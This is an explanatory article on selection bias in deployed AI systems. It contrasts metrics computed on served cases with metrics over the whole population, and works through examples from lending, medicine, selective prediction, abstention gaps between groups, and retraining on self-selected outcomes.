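# Selection bias in deployed AI systems: metrics on served cases and metrics on the whole population

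## What does a deployed system get to see, and what is a served-case metric?

Selection bias is the error that arises when the cases someone measures differ systematically from the cases they want to know about. Pollsters face this problem when only some voters answer the phone. With a deployed AI system, the decisions made by the system or the staff who work with it help determine which outcomes anyone learns. For example, a bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. It then checks its scoring model against its borrowers, trains the next model on them, and reports an accuracy figure that excludes everyone it turned away.

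Systems of this kind are widespread. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, list examples from hospitals, schools, courts, job centres and housing offices, and report that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions. In many of these settings, an institution's decision about a person affects what anyone can later record about that person.

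### Three places where a case can drop out

A lender sees how a loan turns out only after several steps. First, someone has to apply, and people who expect a refusal or have never heard of the lender don't appear in its files. The lender then decides whether to approve the application, which may depend on a model's score, a loan officer's judgement or both. If it refuses, there is no loan to repay or default on. If it approves, it still has to observe the outcome, which takes months or years and isn't always possible. For example, when a borrower pays the loan off early, the lender can't see how the full term would have gone.

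Arrival, decision, and return of the outcome are each a selection step, a point where cases drop out before anyone records how they ended. For a medical test, the patient has to reach a clinic, a clinician has to order the test, and the result has to get into the record. For an AI assistant, a person has to make a request, the assistant has to answer it instead of refusing or handing it over, and the person has to give some sign of whether the answer was good.

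Some losses are easier to notice than others. A refused applicant leaves a completed form with no recorded outcome, whereas someone who never applied leaves no record at all. Losses at the last step are familiar from health research. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) describes studies that lose touch with some patients and then analyse only those who stayed to the end. A model trained on the remaining patients has no information about the outcomes of those who were lost, even though a hospital that deploys it will use it on people like them.

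Sometimes a missing label is recorded as a negative one. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies the common practice of counting hospital patients without a test result as healthy. In the paper's notation, the recorded label is the true condition multiplied by a testing marker (1 if tested, 0 if not), so the data has no visible gaps, and a sick patient whom nobody tested is recorded as a 0. The paper gives the example of women, whom doctors under-test for cardiovascular disease. A model that learns from such records may recommend testing for women less often than for men, which reinforces the under-testing.

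### Older names for the problem

Several fields ran into this problem separately. Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call it verification bias, a term dating to Begg and Greenes in 1983. The definitive test for a disease may be expensive or invasive, so doctors order it mostly for patients who already look ill, and using only those patients to estimate a cheaper test's accuracy gives the wrong result. Begg and Greenes devised an early correction. It calculates the disease rate among patients who had the definitive test, separately for those with positive and negative results on the cheaper test, and applies each rate to the remaining patients with the same result. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, those rates are sound if the cheaper test's result alone determined who had the definitive test, but not if doctors also acted on other things they knew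 about the patient.

The standard reference in economics is Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979). Economists observe wages only for people who work, and these people differ from those who don't in ways that no survey fully captures. Heckman showed that a regression on workers alone behaves like a regression with an omitted variable, which is the effect of selection on the unmeasured influences on wages. An analyst who estimates this variable and adds it to the regression can then use ordinary regression methods. Heckman tried the method on a model of women's labour supply. Chauhan and colleagues point out that it applies only to linear regression, so it doesn't cover most of the methods now used in machine learning.

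*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) coined the machine-learning term "selective labels" for outcomes that can be observed only because an earlier decision allowed them. In its main example, bail, whether a defendant would miss a court date becomes known only if the judge releases that defendant, so a model that predicts missed court dates learns from the people whom judges chose to release. The paper also proposed contraction, a method for comparing models with judges that relies on some judges being more lenient than others.

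### Two metrics from the same month

A hypothetical help service receives 1,000 requests in a month, declines 100 and answers 900. Staff later check every answer and find that 720 were right. In this example, everyone the service exists to help sent a request, so no one is missing from the 1,000 requests.

| Term | Meaning | Help service |
|---|---|---|
| Population | All the cases the operator wants the system to help or judge in a stated period | 1,000 requests |
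| Served cases | Cases the system accepted, answered or acted on | 900 requests |
| Labelled cases | Cases whose true outcome someone later observed | 900 requests |
| Coverage | Served cases as a share of the population | 90% |
| Served-case metric | A metric with the served or labelled cases as its denominator | 720 of 900, or 80% |
| Population metric | A metric with the whole population as its denominator | 720 of 1,000, or 72% |

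Let *m* be the score of one case, here 1 if the request got a right answer and 0 if it did not. Let *S* be 1 if someone sees the case's outcome and 0 otherwise. With *E* for the average, the served-case metric is *E*[*m* | *S* = 1], the average score among cases with *S* = 1, and the population metric is *E*[*m*], the average score over all cases. The two are equal only if the unseen cases would have the same average score as the seen ones.

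Both figures for the help service are correct, but a reader who takes the 80% as the chance that a request gets a right answer will be off by eight points. Standard testing practice makes the same mistake easy. In the formula Liu and colleagues give, a benchmark on historical loan data computes the average squared difference between outcome and prediction among applicants who passed the earlier decision. The deployed model will face all applicants, so the benchmark measures its error on a different group.

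In lending, the accepted applicants are the ones whom a scorecard (a model that turns an application into a credit score) rated least risky, and *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a test on those applicants will overestimate how well the scorecard performs. In diagnostic studies, however, verification bias can make a test look either better or worse than it is.

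The help service is also simpler than most real operations because its staff check every answer. If a company learns about quality only from customers who leave a rating, it has labels for only a fraction of the served cases. A dashboard figure labelled "accuracy on answered requests" then measures accuracy only on rated requests, which are a subset of the served cases, which are themselves a subset of the population.

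### Two questions about the whole population

*E*[*m*] is not fully defined until we specify the score for an unserved case. There are two sensible ways to score one, and people often confuse them.

A declined request can be scored in two ways. Model accuracy on the population is how often the model would be right if it handled every case, so a declined request scores 1 if the model would have answered it correctly. The population outcome rate is the share of all cases that end well, so a declined request scores 1 if it ended well by any route. This second metric therefore depends on the fallback, since a human colleague may take over the declined case or nobody may.

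Suppose nobody handles the 100 requests the help service declines, and all of them end badly. The population outcome rate is then 72%. Model accuracy on the population remains unknown, since nobody has tried the model on those 100. If the operator instead passed them to competent staff, the outcome rate would rise above 72% even though the model hadn't changed. An engineer deciding whether to let the model answer more requests needs to know its accuracy on the population, while a regulator asking whether the service does its job needs the outcome rate.

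Ordinary records are enough to check only some of a model's decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve its small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that the human loan officers had made, the repayment record showed whether the model was right. There was no such record for applicants whom the model would have approved but the officers had refused, and these were the cases that mattered for widening access to credit.

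Records can also omit one party's losses. In D'Amour's example, a bad loan shows up in the data and costs the lender money, but repayment records don't include the harm to an applicant who was wrongly refused. Counting every applicant in the denominator doesn't solve the problem by itself. Lakkaraju and colleagues define a failure rate as the share of the entire population that a decision-maker accepts and that then turns out badly, so a lender who approves nobody has a failure rate of zero. The measure makes sense only alongside an acceptance rate, and they compare algorithms on both.

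High accuracy, even on the whole population, does not guarantee a good outcome rate either. Liu and colleagues discuss a US programme that scored people on unemployment benefits by how long they would probably stay on them, and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. Its developers made better predictions than earlier models in other states. Yet the predicted length of a claim was largely unrelated to how much the services helped, so better predictions did little to direct help to the people who would gain from it. As a contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. Graduation depends on the whole programme, including the advisers, and a trial can measure it without establishing how accurate the predictions were.

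### Why an outcome is missing

How far a served-case metric can mislead depends on why the other outcomes are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations, a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. According to *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013), Rubin's paper did not yet mention "missing completely at random". Below, *X* stands for the features on file and *y* for the outcome, known or not. The lending examples follow Kozodoi and colleagues.

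**Missing completely at random** means that the chance of seeing an outcome depends on neither *X* nor *y*. A lender who approved applications by lottery would produce such data, and its served-case metric would match the population value apart from random variation. Lenders do not normally do this, and Kozodoi and colleagues set the case aside for credit scoring, although they obtained one sample of randomly approved loans to test their methods.

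Outcomes are **missing at random** when, given the recorded features, whether an outcome is seen does not depend on the outcome itself: *P*(*S* = 1 | *X*, *y*) = *P*(*S* = 1 | *X*). The selection need not be random in the everyday sense. A lender that always follows the same scorecard meets this condition, as does one that has changed scorecards but documented every change. In both cases, two applicants with identical files had the same chance of a loan, whether or not they would have repaid it.

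The served-case metric is still wrong in this situation, because the accepted applicants are safer than the rest. But an analyst may be able to repair it by giving extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. This repair needs overlap, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed. The textbook example, a scorecard with a hard cut-off, satisfies missing at random but not overlap. It approves nobody below the cut-off, so the rejected applicants have no accepted counterparts to weight. Chang and Wiens describe the same difficulty in hospitals, where a patient either has the symptoms that justify a test or does not.

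Outcomes are **missing not at random** when, among cases with the same recorded features, whether an outcome is seen depends on the outcome itself. Suppose a scorecard approves an applicant, but a loan officer refuses the loan because of a County Court Judgment (an English court's order to pay a debt). If the judgment is not a recorded feature, two applicants can have identical recorded features, but the lender won't see the outcome of the one more likely to default. Reweighting by the recorded features cannot correct for this. The same problem occurs when a lender loses access to a feature that an old scorecard used, for instance because privacy rules changed.

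These last two situations differ by degree. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) models the chance of seeing an outcome as a logistic function of the features and the outcome itself. If the coefficient on the outcome is zero, the data are missing at random. The further the coefficient is from zero, the more the data depart from missing at random.

Nobody can calculate that coefficient from the records alone. *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) states that whether values are missing at random "cannot be determined empirically". A direct check would need the missing outcomes. Any argument that values are missing at random therefore has to rest on knowledge of how people made the decisions. That argument is strong for a lender with complete logs and no manual overrides, but much weaker for a bail judge, who watches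 the defendant in court and reacts to things that no dataset contains. An AI assistant whose developer relies on user ratings is probably more like the judge, since whether a user leaves a rating may well depend on whether the answer helped.

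## How can the served-case number rise while the population does worse?

An operator can raise the success rate on served cases by improving the system's answers or by having it decline more of the requests it would have gotten wrong. A dashboard that counts only answered requests shows the same rise either way. Whether users are better off depends on how many the system now turns away and what happens to those people next.

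### One identity, three quantities

Every case in the population is either served or unserved, so the population outcome rate is a weighted average over the two groups. Write *c* for coverage, *a* for the share of served cases that end well, and *u* for the share of unserved cases that end well by some other route. Then:

population outcome rate = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *u*

This follows from arithmetic, however the system selects its cases. A served-case metric measures *a* but not *c* or *u*. The operator can usually get *c* from its logs, as long as everyone who needed help sent a request. Getting *u* is harder because it depends on what happened to people after the system had finished with them, and often nobody records that.

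Now suppose the operator of the help service releases version 2, which declines any request it isn't fairly confident about. Out of 1,000 requests it serves 600 and gets 540 right. The served-case rate rises from 80% to 90%, while the number of right answers falls by 180. The table gives the population outcome rate for each version at different levels of success for the fallback.

| Share of unserved requests the fallback solves | Version 1 (serves 900) | Version 2 (serves 600) |
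|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72% | 54% |
| 50% | 77% | 74% |
| 60% | 78% | 78% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% |

If unserved requests go unsolved, version 2 lowers the population outcome rate by 18 points in the same month that the dashboard shows a 10-point gain. If a fallback solves half of those requests, the loss is 3 points. If the fallback solves enough of them, version 2 is the better service.

Version 2 does better overall only if 0.54 + 0.4*u* is greater than 0.72 + 0.1*u*, which means *u* must be above 60%. It sends 300 more requests to the fallback than version 1 and produces 180 fewer right answers itself, so the fallback has to solve more than 180 of those 300 for version 2 to do better. For any two versions with different coverage, the break-even value of *u* is (*c*₁*a*₁ − *c*₂*a*₂) / (*c*₁ − *c*₂).

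This calculation assumes that the fallback does equally well under both versions, which may be false. Staff who could solve 80% of 100 requests might solve only 60% of 400. Version 1 would then deliver 720 + 80 = 800 good outcomes and version 2 only 540 + 240 = 780. The identity also covers only one month, so it leaves out users who give up on the service and any later version that the operator trains on the 600 answered requests.

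### When serving fewer cases is right

Declining a request makes sense when the fallback is more likely to solve it than the model is. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, who derived the best rules for balancing a classifier's errors against the penalty for declining a case.

In the population outcome rate, a wrong answer counts the same as no answer, but a user who follows bad instructions may end up worse off than one who got none. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an unsolved request 0 and a wrong answer −1. Before any fallback, version 1 scores 720 − 180 = 540 and version 2 scores 540 − 60 = 480. With these scores, the break-even falls from 60% to 20%. If a wrong answer scores −1.5, the two versions tie even with no fallback.

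So version 2 would be the right choice for some real services and would do a lot of harm in others, even though the served-case rate is 90% in all of them. To choose between the versions, the operator needs to know how good the fallback is and how harmful a wrong answer is.

Designers often take the quality of the fallback for granted. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines systems that withhold uncertain predictions from a human decision-maker, who then decides unaided. Designers of such systems presume that people do better alone on those cases, which the paper calls "frequently unwarranted". In its two case studies, consumer credit and the risk of reoffending, the human has no more access to the future outcome than the model does. The paper is a legal and conceptual analysis, so it doesn't measure how well the humans do. But a case that is hard for the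 model may well be hard for a person too, and a fallback's record on easy cases is weak evidence of how it will do on hard ones.

### Precision can rise while recall falls

The same trade-off appears in systems that flag cases, such as a fraud detector or a program that searches hospital records for patients with a disease. Let *TP* be the number of cases the system flags correctly, *FP* the number it flags wrongly, and *FN* the number of real cases it misses. Precision is *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*), the share of flagged cases that are real. Recall is *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*), the share of real cases that the system flags.

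If the operator raises the score a case needs before the system flags it, the cases still flagged are a subset of the old ones, so *TP* can't rise. The number of real cases in the population hasn't changed, so recall can't rise either. Precision usually rises, because the lowest-scoring flagged cases drop out, and with a useful score those are the most likely to be false alarms.

Precision is a served-case metric because its denominator is the number of flagged cases. Recall also depends on *FN*, the number of positive cases the system didn't flag. A reviewer who checks only the flagged cases, even all of them, can therefore calculate precision exactly but can't calculate recall.

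*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) illustrates this problem with the example of a language model that labels job postings as remote or not. A researcher who read a sample of the postings flagged as remote would find the label almost always right, and would probably stop checking. But the remote postings that the model missed distort the later statistical analysis, and the size of the distortion depends on which postings they were as well as how many.

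Checking some unflagged cases solves the problem only if the analyst corrects for the share that was checked. Suppose reviewers read the file of every flagged patient and one in ten of the others. They will find roughly a tenth of the missed cases, so recall calculated from the reviewed files alone will be too high. To correct this, the analyst has to count each missed case they find ten times. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tested corrections of this kind in 162 simulated scenarios in which reviewers checked all the flagged patients. Without a correction, precision was unaffected, but estimates of the algorithm's overall performance were substantially biased. Correcting for the unequal checking removed most of the bias. The corrected estimates of recall were less accurate when the chance of a check depended on the patient's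 true condition, which is the missing-not-at-random situation again.

### Selective prediction and the curve of error against coverage

Machine-learning researchers call deliberate declining "selective prediction." The model attaches a confidence score to each case and abstains when the score is below a threshold. A chatbot that declines questions it is unsure about does a version of this. Unlike the operator of a live service, researchers have test sets that include the right answer for every case, so they can check how well the model would have done on the cases it declined.

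Researchers usually report a curve of error against coverage instead of a single number. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) computes the curve by ranking the *n* test cases from most to least confident. For each *i* from 1 to *n*, it divides the number of errors among the top *i* cases by *i*, which gives the error at a coverage of *i*/*n*. The curve shows how the served-case error changes as the model answers more cases. If the confidence scores are informative, the error is low at low coverage and climbs to the model's ordinary error rate at full coverage.

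Suppose version 2 of the help service is just version 1 with a stricter threshold. The two versions are two points on one curve, with 20% error at 90% coverage and 10% error at 60%. The operator has moved along the curve without improving the model.

Comparing the served-case accuracy of different models at different coverage can also mislead. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives the best accuracy a model could reach at each level of coverage *c* if its confidence scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one. For a model that is right on a share *A* of all cases, the limit is 100% at any coverage up to *A*, and *A*/*c* at higher coverage. A model that is right on 72% of all cases could therefore show 90% accuracy at 80% coverage, and 100% at 72% coverage.

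For the help service, we can work backwards from the served-case results to the possible accuracy over all 1,000 requests. Version 1 got 720 requests right and declined 100, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 82%, depending on how many of the declined requests it would have got right. Version 2 got 540 right and declined 400, so its range is 54% to 94%. The second range contains the first, so we can't tell from the served-case rates which version is more accurate.

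Real models fall short of the ideal curve, partly because their confidence scores rank cases in the wrong order. A common fix is to rescale the scores so that, for example, the model is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. Rabanser and Papernot find that this does little for selective prediction, because rescaling rarely changes the order of the cases. An operator who wants fewer errors at the same coverage needs a better ranking or a better model.

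At equal coverage on the same test set, the system with the lower error has given more right answers, so the comparison is fair. But two systems' error curves can cross as coverage changes, so researchers often average the error over all levels of coverage to get one score. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this average puts too much weight on a few confident mistakes. If the model's most confident answer is wrong, the error is 100% at the first point of the curve, at least 50% at the second and at least 33% at the third. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one method had better accuracy and a better confidence ranking than its rival but a worse average. The cause was a handful of the better method's 446 errors, on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

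Traub and colleagues divide the errors by all the cases instead of the answered ones. Version 1 of the help service then has an error of 180 in 1,000, or 18%, and version 2 has 60 in 1,000, or 6%. At a single threshold, this measure has the same weakness as the failure rate of Lakkaraju and colleagues, since a system that answers nothing has an error of zero. Traub and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the measure over all thresholds, so a method gains nothing from choosing a low coverage. When they compared 13 ways of scoring confidence, switching to this average changed the top three on five of the six datasets. The average is useful for choosing a method, but a live service runs at one threshold, so its operator still needs the identity.

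### Abstention can widen the gaps between groups

The identity applies to each group of users separately, with that group's own coverage, served-case rate and fallback. The average can therefore rise while some groups do worse.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. In each, models tend to rely on a shortcut that usually works. For instance, most blond celebrities in the CelebA photographs are women, so a model that predicts hair colour relies on gender and does badly on blond men. The researchers trained an ordinary model on each dataset without giving it group labels, then raised the confidence threshold step by step and tracked each group's accuracy on the cases the model still answered.

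Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the model answered less. Results for the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answered everything, were much less encouraging:

- On CelebA, its accuracy fell. The more confident the model was about a case in this group, the more likely it was to be wrong.
- On three datasets, its accuracy sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell.
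- On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell from 100% to 50%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues also asked whether the worst group did badly only because it started from a lower base. They compared each real system with a reference that had the same number of right and wrong answers at each threshold, but spread them without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse on the worst group than the reference did, so abstention was helping the groups that were already doing well.

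A threshold removes the cases the model is unsure about, which helps when most of the errors are among them. But in a group where the model has learned the wrong shortcut, it makes many errors with high confidence, and the threshold doesn't remove those. For a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, the paper proves that a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy if the model was right on more than half of that group to begin with, and lowers it otherwise.

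In one of the X-ray results, the model's task was to detect fluid around the lung, but it used a shortcut, detecting the chest tubes that doctors use to treat the fluid. It tended to do worst on patients with fluid but no tube. This could matter outside a laboratory because those patients may still need a diagnosis.

However, the researchers chose these datasets because earlier work had shown that models learn shortcuts on them, and they strengthened the shortcut in the X-ray data by selecting which images to train on. The experiments show that abstention can widen gaps, but not how often it does so in deployed systems.

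Later results are mixed. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) found the same pattern in models that predict a number. On insurance data, the minority group's error grew as a standard method answered fewer cases. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (*The Margin Knows the Background*, 2026) tested three pretrained image models with a threshold meant to give 80% coverage. On photographs of birds against matching or mismatched backgrounds, coverage for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 points below the overall figure. For one of the models, the worst group's error was 28.1%, against 22.7% for a reference like the one that Jones and colleagues built. A different confidence score cut the coverage gap to between 4 and 6 points but slightly increased errors overall. On a second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, the worst setting did not do clearly worse than the reference,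 and the alternative score raised error in that setting by 5 to 7 points.

Abstention can also be fairly even across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how school pupils will perform. At 80% coverage, the models abstained on 19% to 22% of cases for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender alike. But the rate rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones.

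To reduce the gaps between groups, an operator can train the model to minimise the error of the worst group. Jones and colleagues got much better results from models trained this way. These models had similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, and a stricter threshold improved accuracy for the worst group too. The training method needs group labels, which many operators don't have. Another approach is to cap the error rate within each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that, under its own version of this method, a group that is difficult for the model will get fewer answers. The group's served-case error then looks fine because the system has stopped serving much of the group. Sargeant and colleagues give the example of loan applicants from groups with little credit data, who would go to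 manual review more often and wait longer for a decision. Auditors therefore have to report each group's coverage alongside its accuracy, and check how the fallback treats each group.

### Comparing both versions on the same cases

In their experiments, Jones and colleagues changed only the threshold and kept the model and test cases the same. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, although no prediction improved. In a live service, a new version usually changes both the model and the threshold, and the requests also differ from month to month. Running both versions on one fixed set of cases separates these effects.

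Suppose the operator of the help service does this, and all 600 requests that version 2 answers are among the 900 that version 1 answered. Two quite different results would fit the dashboard figures.

In one scenario, version 1 also got 540 of the 600 cases right. It got 180 of the other 300 right, or 60%, and version 2 no longer serves those 300. The entire rise from 80% to 90% then comes from the change in the mix of cases.

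In the other case, version 1 got 480 of the 600 right and 240 of the other 300. That is 80% on both sets, so the 10-point rise comes entirely from better answers and not from the change in mix. The break-even for version 2 as released is still 60%, but the operator could do better by keeping the new model and relaxing its threshold. If the new model did no worse than the old one on the 300 requests it had been declining, it would get at least 540 + 240 = 780 right, and the population outcome rate would be at least 78% even with no fallback.

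If the operator takes the fixed set from requests that version 1 answered, the 100 that version 1 declined are missing, and the comparison can't show whether version 2 would handle them better. A random sample of all incoming requests avoids this, provided that both versions have to answer every request in the sample and staff grade the results. A help service can do this because staff can grade answers that no user saw, but a lender can't do the same with its old files, which hold no repayment record for the applicants it refused.

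## What happens when a system retrains on outcomes its own decisions produced?

When an operator retrains a system, the new model usually learns from the cases the old one served. For example, version 3 of the help service would learn from the 600 requests that version 2 answered, but not from the 400 it declined unless staff had also graded answers to those.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, describe this process for a system with a fixed cut-off. With retraining, it becomes a loop:

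1. The operator deploys a model.
2. New cases arrive, and the operator sees their features.
3. The model scores every case, and the system accepts those at or above a threshold.
4. The operator learns the outcomes of the accepted cases.
5. The operator trains the next model on those outcomes and deploys it.

### A wrong refusal produces no evidence

When the system accepts a case it should have refused, the bad outcome is recorded and the next model can learn from it. Wrongly refused cases leave no recorded outcome, so nothing in the data would lead the next model to score similar cases differently.

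Suppose the help service keeps a record for each type of request, and answers a type only while at least 80% of its past answers to that type were right. The model is right on 85% of questions about refunds, but by bad luck only seven of its first ten answers are right. The service stops answering these questions and gets no new results, so the record stays at 70% indefinitely. The model is right on only 75% of questions about deliveries, but it gets nine of its first ten right. The service keeps answering these questions until the record, drifting down towards 75%, falls below 80%. The service therefore corrects its overestimate for deliveries but not its underestimate for refunds.

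A model that is right 85% of the time has about an 18% chance of getting seven or fewer of its first ten answers right. If the service handled 100 types of request with that accuracy on each, it would wrongly drop about 18 of them after ten answers each. The served-case metric wouldn't show this, and waiting for more data wouldn't help, because all the new data would come from the types it still serves.

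Real models generalise from one type of case to another, so good results on similar requests might raise the score of a type the system has stopped serving. But that depends on the assumptions built into the model about how the types resemble each other, and the operator has no outcomes from the dropped type to check them against.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a lender who learns from the loans approved under a fixed threshold will end up with a worse threshold than the best one available. A cautious start made this worse in the paper's simulations, where very strict initial thresholds led to lending rules that were useless to the lender, even though those rules accepted both groups of applicants at equal rates.

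### Apple tasting

Computer scientists study one-sided feedback as "apple tasting", a name taken from Long, Helmbold and Littlestone's *Apple tasting* (2000). A learner looks at apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it.

*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples that show how much it matters which decisions produce feedback. Both involve an unlimited number of varieties of apple. If exactly one variety is rotten, the learner can taste everything until it bites into that variety and then avoid it, making only one mistake. If exactly one variety is good, a learner that was told the truth about every apple could also make only one mistake, by discarding everything until it learned that it had discarded a good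 apple. But a learner that has to taste an apple to find out may throw away the good variety every time if it discards everything, and if it tastes everything, nearly every taste may be a mistake. Even with the best strategy, its number of mistakes grows with the square root of *T*, the number of apples.

Raman and colleagues quote a general bound from the original article. If a method with full feedback would wrongly taste at most *M*₊ apples and wrongly discard at most *M*₋, then a randomised version of it with one-sided feedback makes at most *M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋) mistakes on average.

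The square root comes from balancing two kinds of mistakes. If, with a small probability *p*, the learner tastes each apple it would otherwise discard, it wastes at most *pT* tastes on rotten apples. It also discovers a wrong discard only after making it 1/*p* times on average, which adds up to *M*₋/*p* mistakes. The sum of the two is smallest when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*), where it equals 2√(*T* × *M*₋). With 10,000 apples and *M*₋ = 1, the learner should taste 1% of its discards and can expect at most 200 mistakes from this source.

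In the retraining loop, the operator never deliberately accepts a case that scored below the threshold. In the notation above, *p* is zero, so *M*₋/*p* has no upper limit, and a wrong refusal can persist for as long as the system runs.

Real outcomes are noisy, but Raman and colleagues show that a learner with one-sided feedback can still learn any class of rules that a learner with full feedback could. Over *T* cases, it can keep the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best rule in the class to roughly √*T* growth. To do this, it must still accept some cases that look bad.

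### One round of retraining, worked through

Retraining can make a model much more confident in its wrong refusals while its results on accepted cases improve. Valdrighi and colleagues show this with a small example, Proposition 3.1 in their paper.

Every case in the example has a positive outcome (for instance, every applicant would repay). Each case has a single feature *x*, which is −1 for 90% of cases and 1 for the other 10%. The model has a single parameter θ, which can range from 0 to a limit *B*. It gives each case the score θ*x* and converts the score to a probability of a positive outcome with the logistic formula, 1/(1 + *e*^(−θ*x*)). The system accepts a case if its score is at least 0, meaning a probability of at least 50%.

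The error measure in the example is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Since every outcome is positive, the loss is log(1 + *e*^(−θ)) for a case with *x* = 1 and log(1 + *e*^θ) for a case with *x* = −1.

Suppose *B* = 3 and θ starts at 0.1. The system accepts cases with *x* = 1, which score 0.1, and rejects cases with *x* = −1, which score −0.1. The accepted cases make up 10% of the population, and all of them turn out well.

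Now the operator retrains on the accepted cases. The loss on them is log(1 + *e*^(−θ)), which falls as θ rises, so the best fit is the largest value allowed, θ = 3. The loss on the accepted cases falls from 0.644 to 0.049. The loss on the population goes from

0.9 × 0.744 + 0.1 × 0.644 = 0.734

to

0.9 × 3.049 + 0.1 × 0.049 = 2.749.

If the operator had seen every outcome, it would have minimised 0.9 × log(1 + *e*^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + *e*^(−θ)) instead. This expression increases with θ over the allowed range, so it is smallest at θ = 0. Every case then scores exactly 0, and the system accepts them all.

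| | Start (θ = 0.1) | Retrained on accepted cases (θ = 3) | Retrained on all cases (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a good outcome, *x* = 1 | 52.5% | 95.3% | 50% |
| Predicted chance of a good outcome, *x* = −1 | 47.5% | 4.7% | 50% |
| Loss on the cases the starting model accepts (*x* = 1) | 0.644 | 0.049 | 0.693 |
| Loss on the population | 0.734 | 2.749 | 0.693 |
| Share of cases accepted | 10% | 10% | 100% |

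The damage comes entirely from training on one group and extrapolating to another. The population stays the same throughout, and nobody changes their behavior in response to the model.

Coverage doesn't change either. Both θ = 0.1 and θ = 3 accept the same 10% of cases, so an operator who tracked coverage alongside the served-case loss would see an improvement and no warning sign. The population outcome rate also stays the same, because every case gets the same decision as before. But the model's estimate for the people it refuses gets worse. They were borderline at the start, so an operator who lowered the cut-off to 45% would have accepted all of them and learned that they were good cases. After retraining, their estimated chance is only 4.7%, so lowering the cut-off to 45% would no longer reach them.

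The example is deliberately extreme. The model has only one parameter, so raising its prediction for *x* = 1 lowers its prediction for *x* = −1. A model that could also add a constant to every score could predict good outcomes for everyone, although training on the accepted cases alone wouldn't force it to. The proposition shows that the gap between the two ways of retraining can be as wide as the parameter's allowed range, but it doesn't establish how wide the gap is for real systems.

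### The convergence guarantee that no longer holds

Valdrighi and colleagues asked whether an earlier theorem about retraining still holds when some outcomes are missing. The theorem comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which studies predictions that change the outcomes they are meant to predict. For instance, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Each new model is then trained on data from a population that the previous model has altered, so repeated retraining may never converge.

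Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization. In each round, the operator deploys a model, collects data on how the population behaves under it, and picks the model with the lowest average loss on that data as the next one to deploy. The operator hopes to reach a "performatively stable" model, which already has the lowest average loss on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

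"Performative Prediction" gives an example in which the outcome is a biased coin flip whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose the true probability is 70% plus a fifth of the number of points by which the prediction exceeds 50%. If the model first predicts 50%, the true rate is 70%. Once the operator retrains the model and deploys a prediction of 70%, the rate rises to 74%. The next round of retraining raises it to 74.8%, and the sequence approaches 75%, where the prediction matches the true rate.

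The theorem gives a general condition under which this happens. Let ε measure how strongly the population responds to a change in the model, β how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the models converge to it if that ratio is below 1.

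The theorem assumes that the operator sees the outcome of every case. In Proposition 3.1 the population doesn't respond to the model, so ε is zero, and retraining on all the outcomes would reach the stable model, θ = 0, in one round. Retraining on accepted cases instead goes to θ = 3 and stays there, because θ = 3 accepts the same cases and so produces the same training data. The models still converge in this example, but the operator loses the guarantee that they converge to the stable model for the whole population.

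The cut-off also makes the training data change abruptly, while the theorem relies on small changes in the model having small effects on the data. At θ = 0 the operator sees everyone's outcome, but at any value above 0 it sees only 10% of outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a retraining method that assumes the worst about the missing outcomes and keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable one.

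### Sending officers to where the records are

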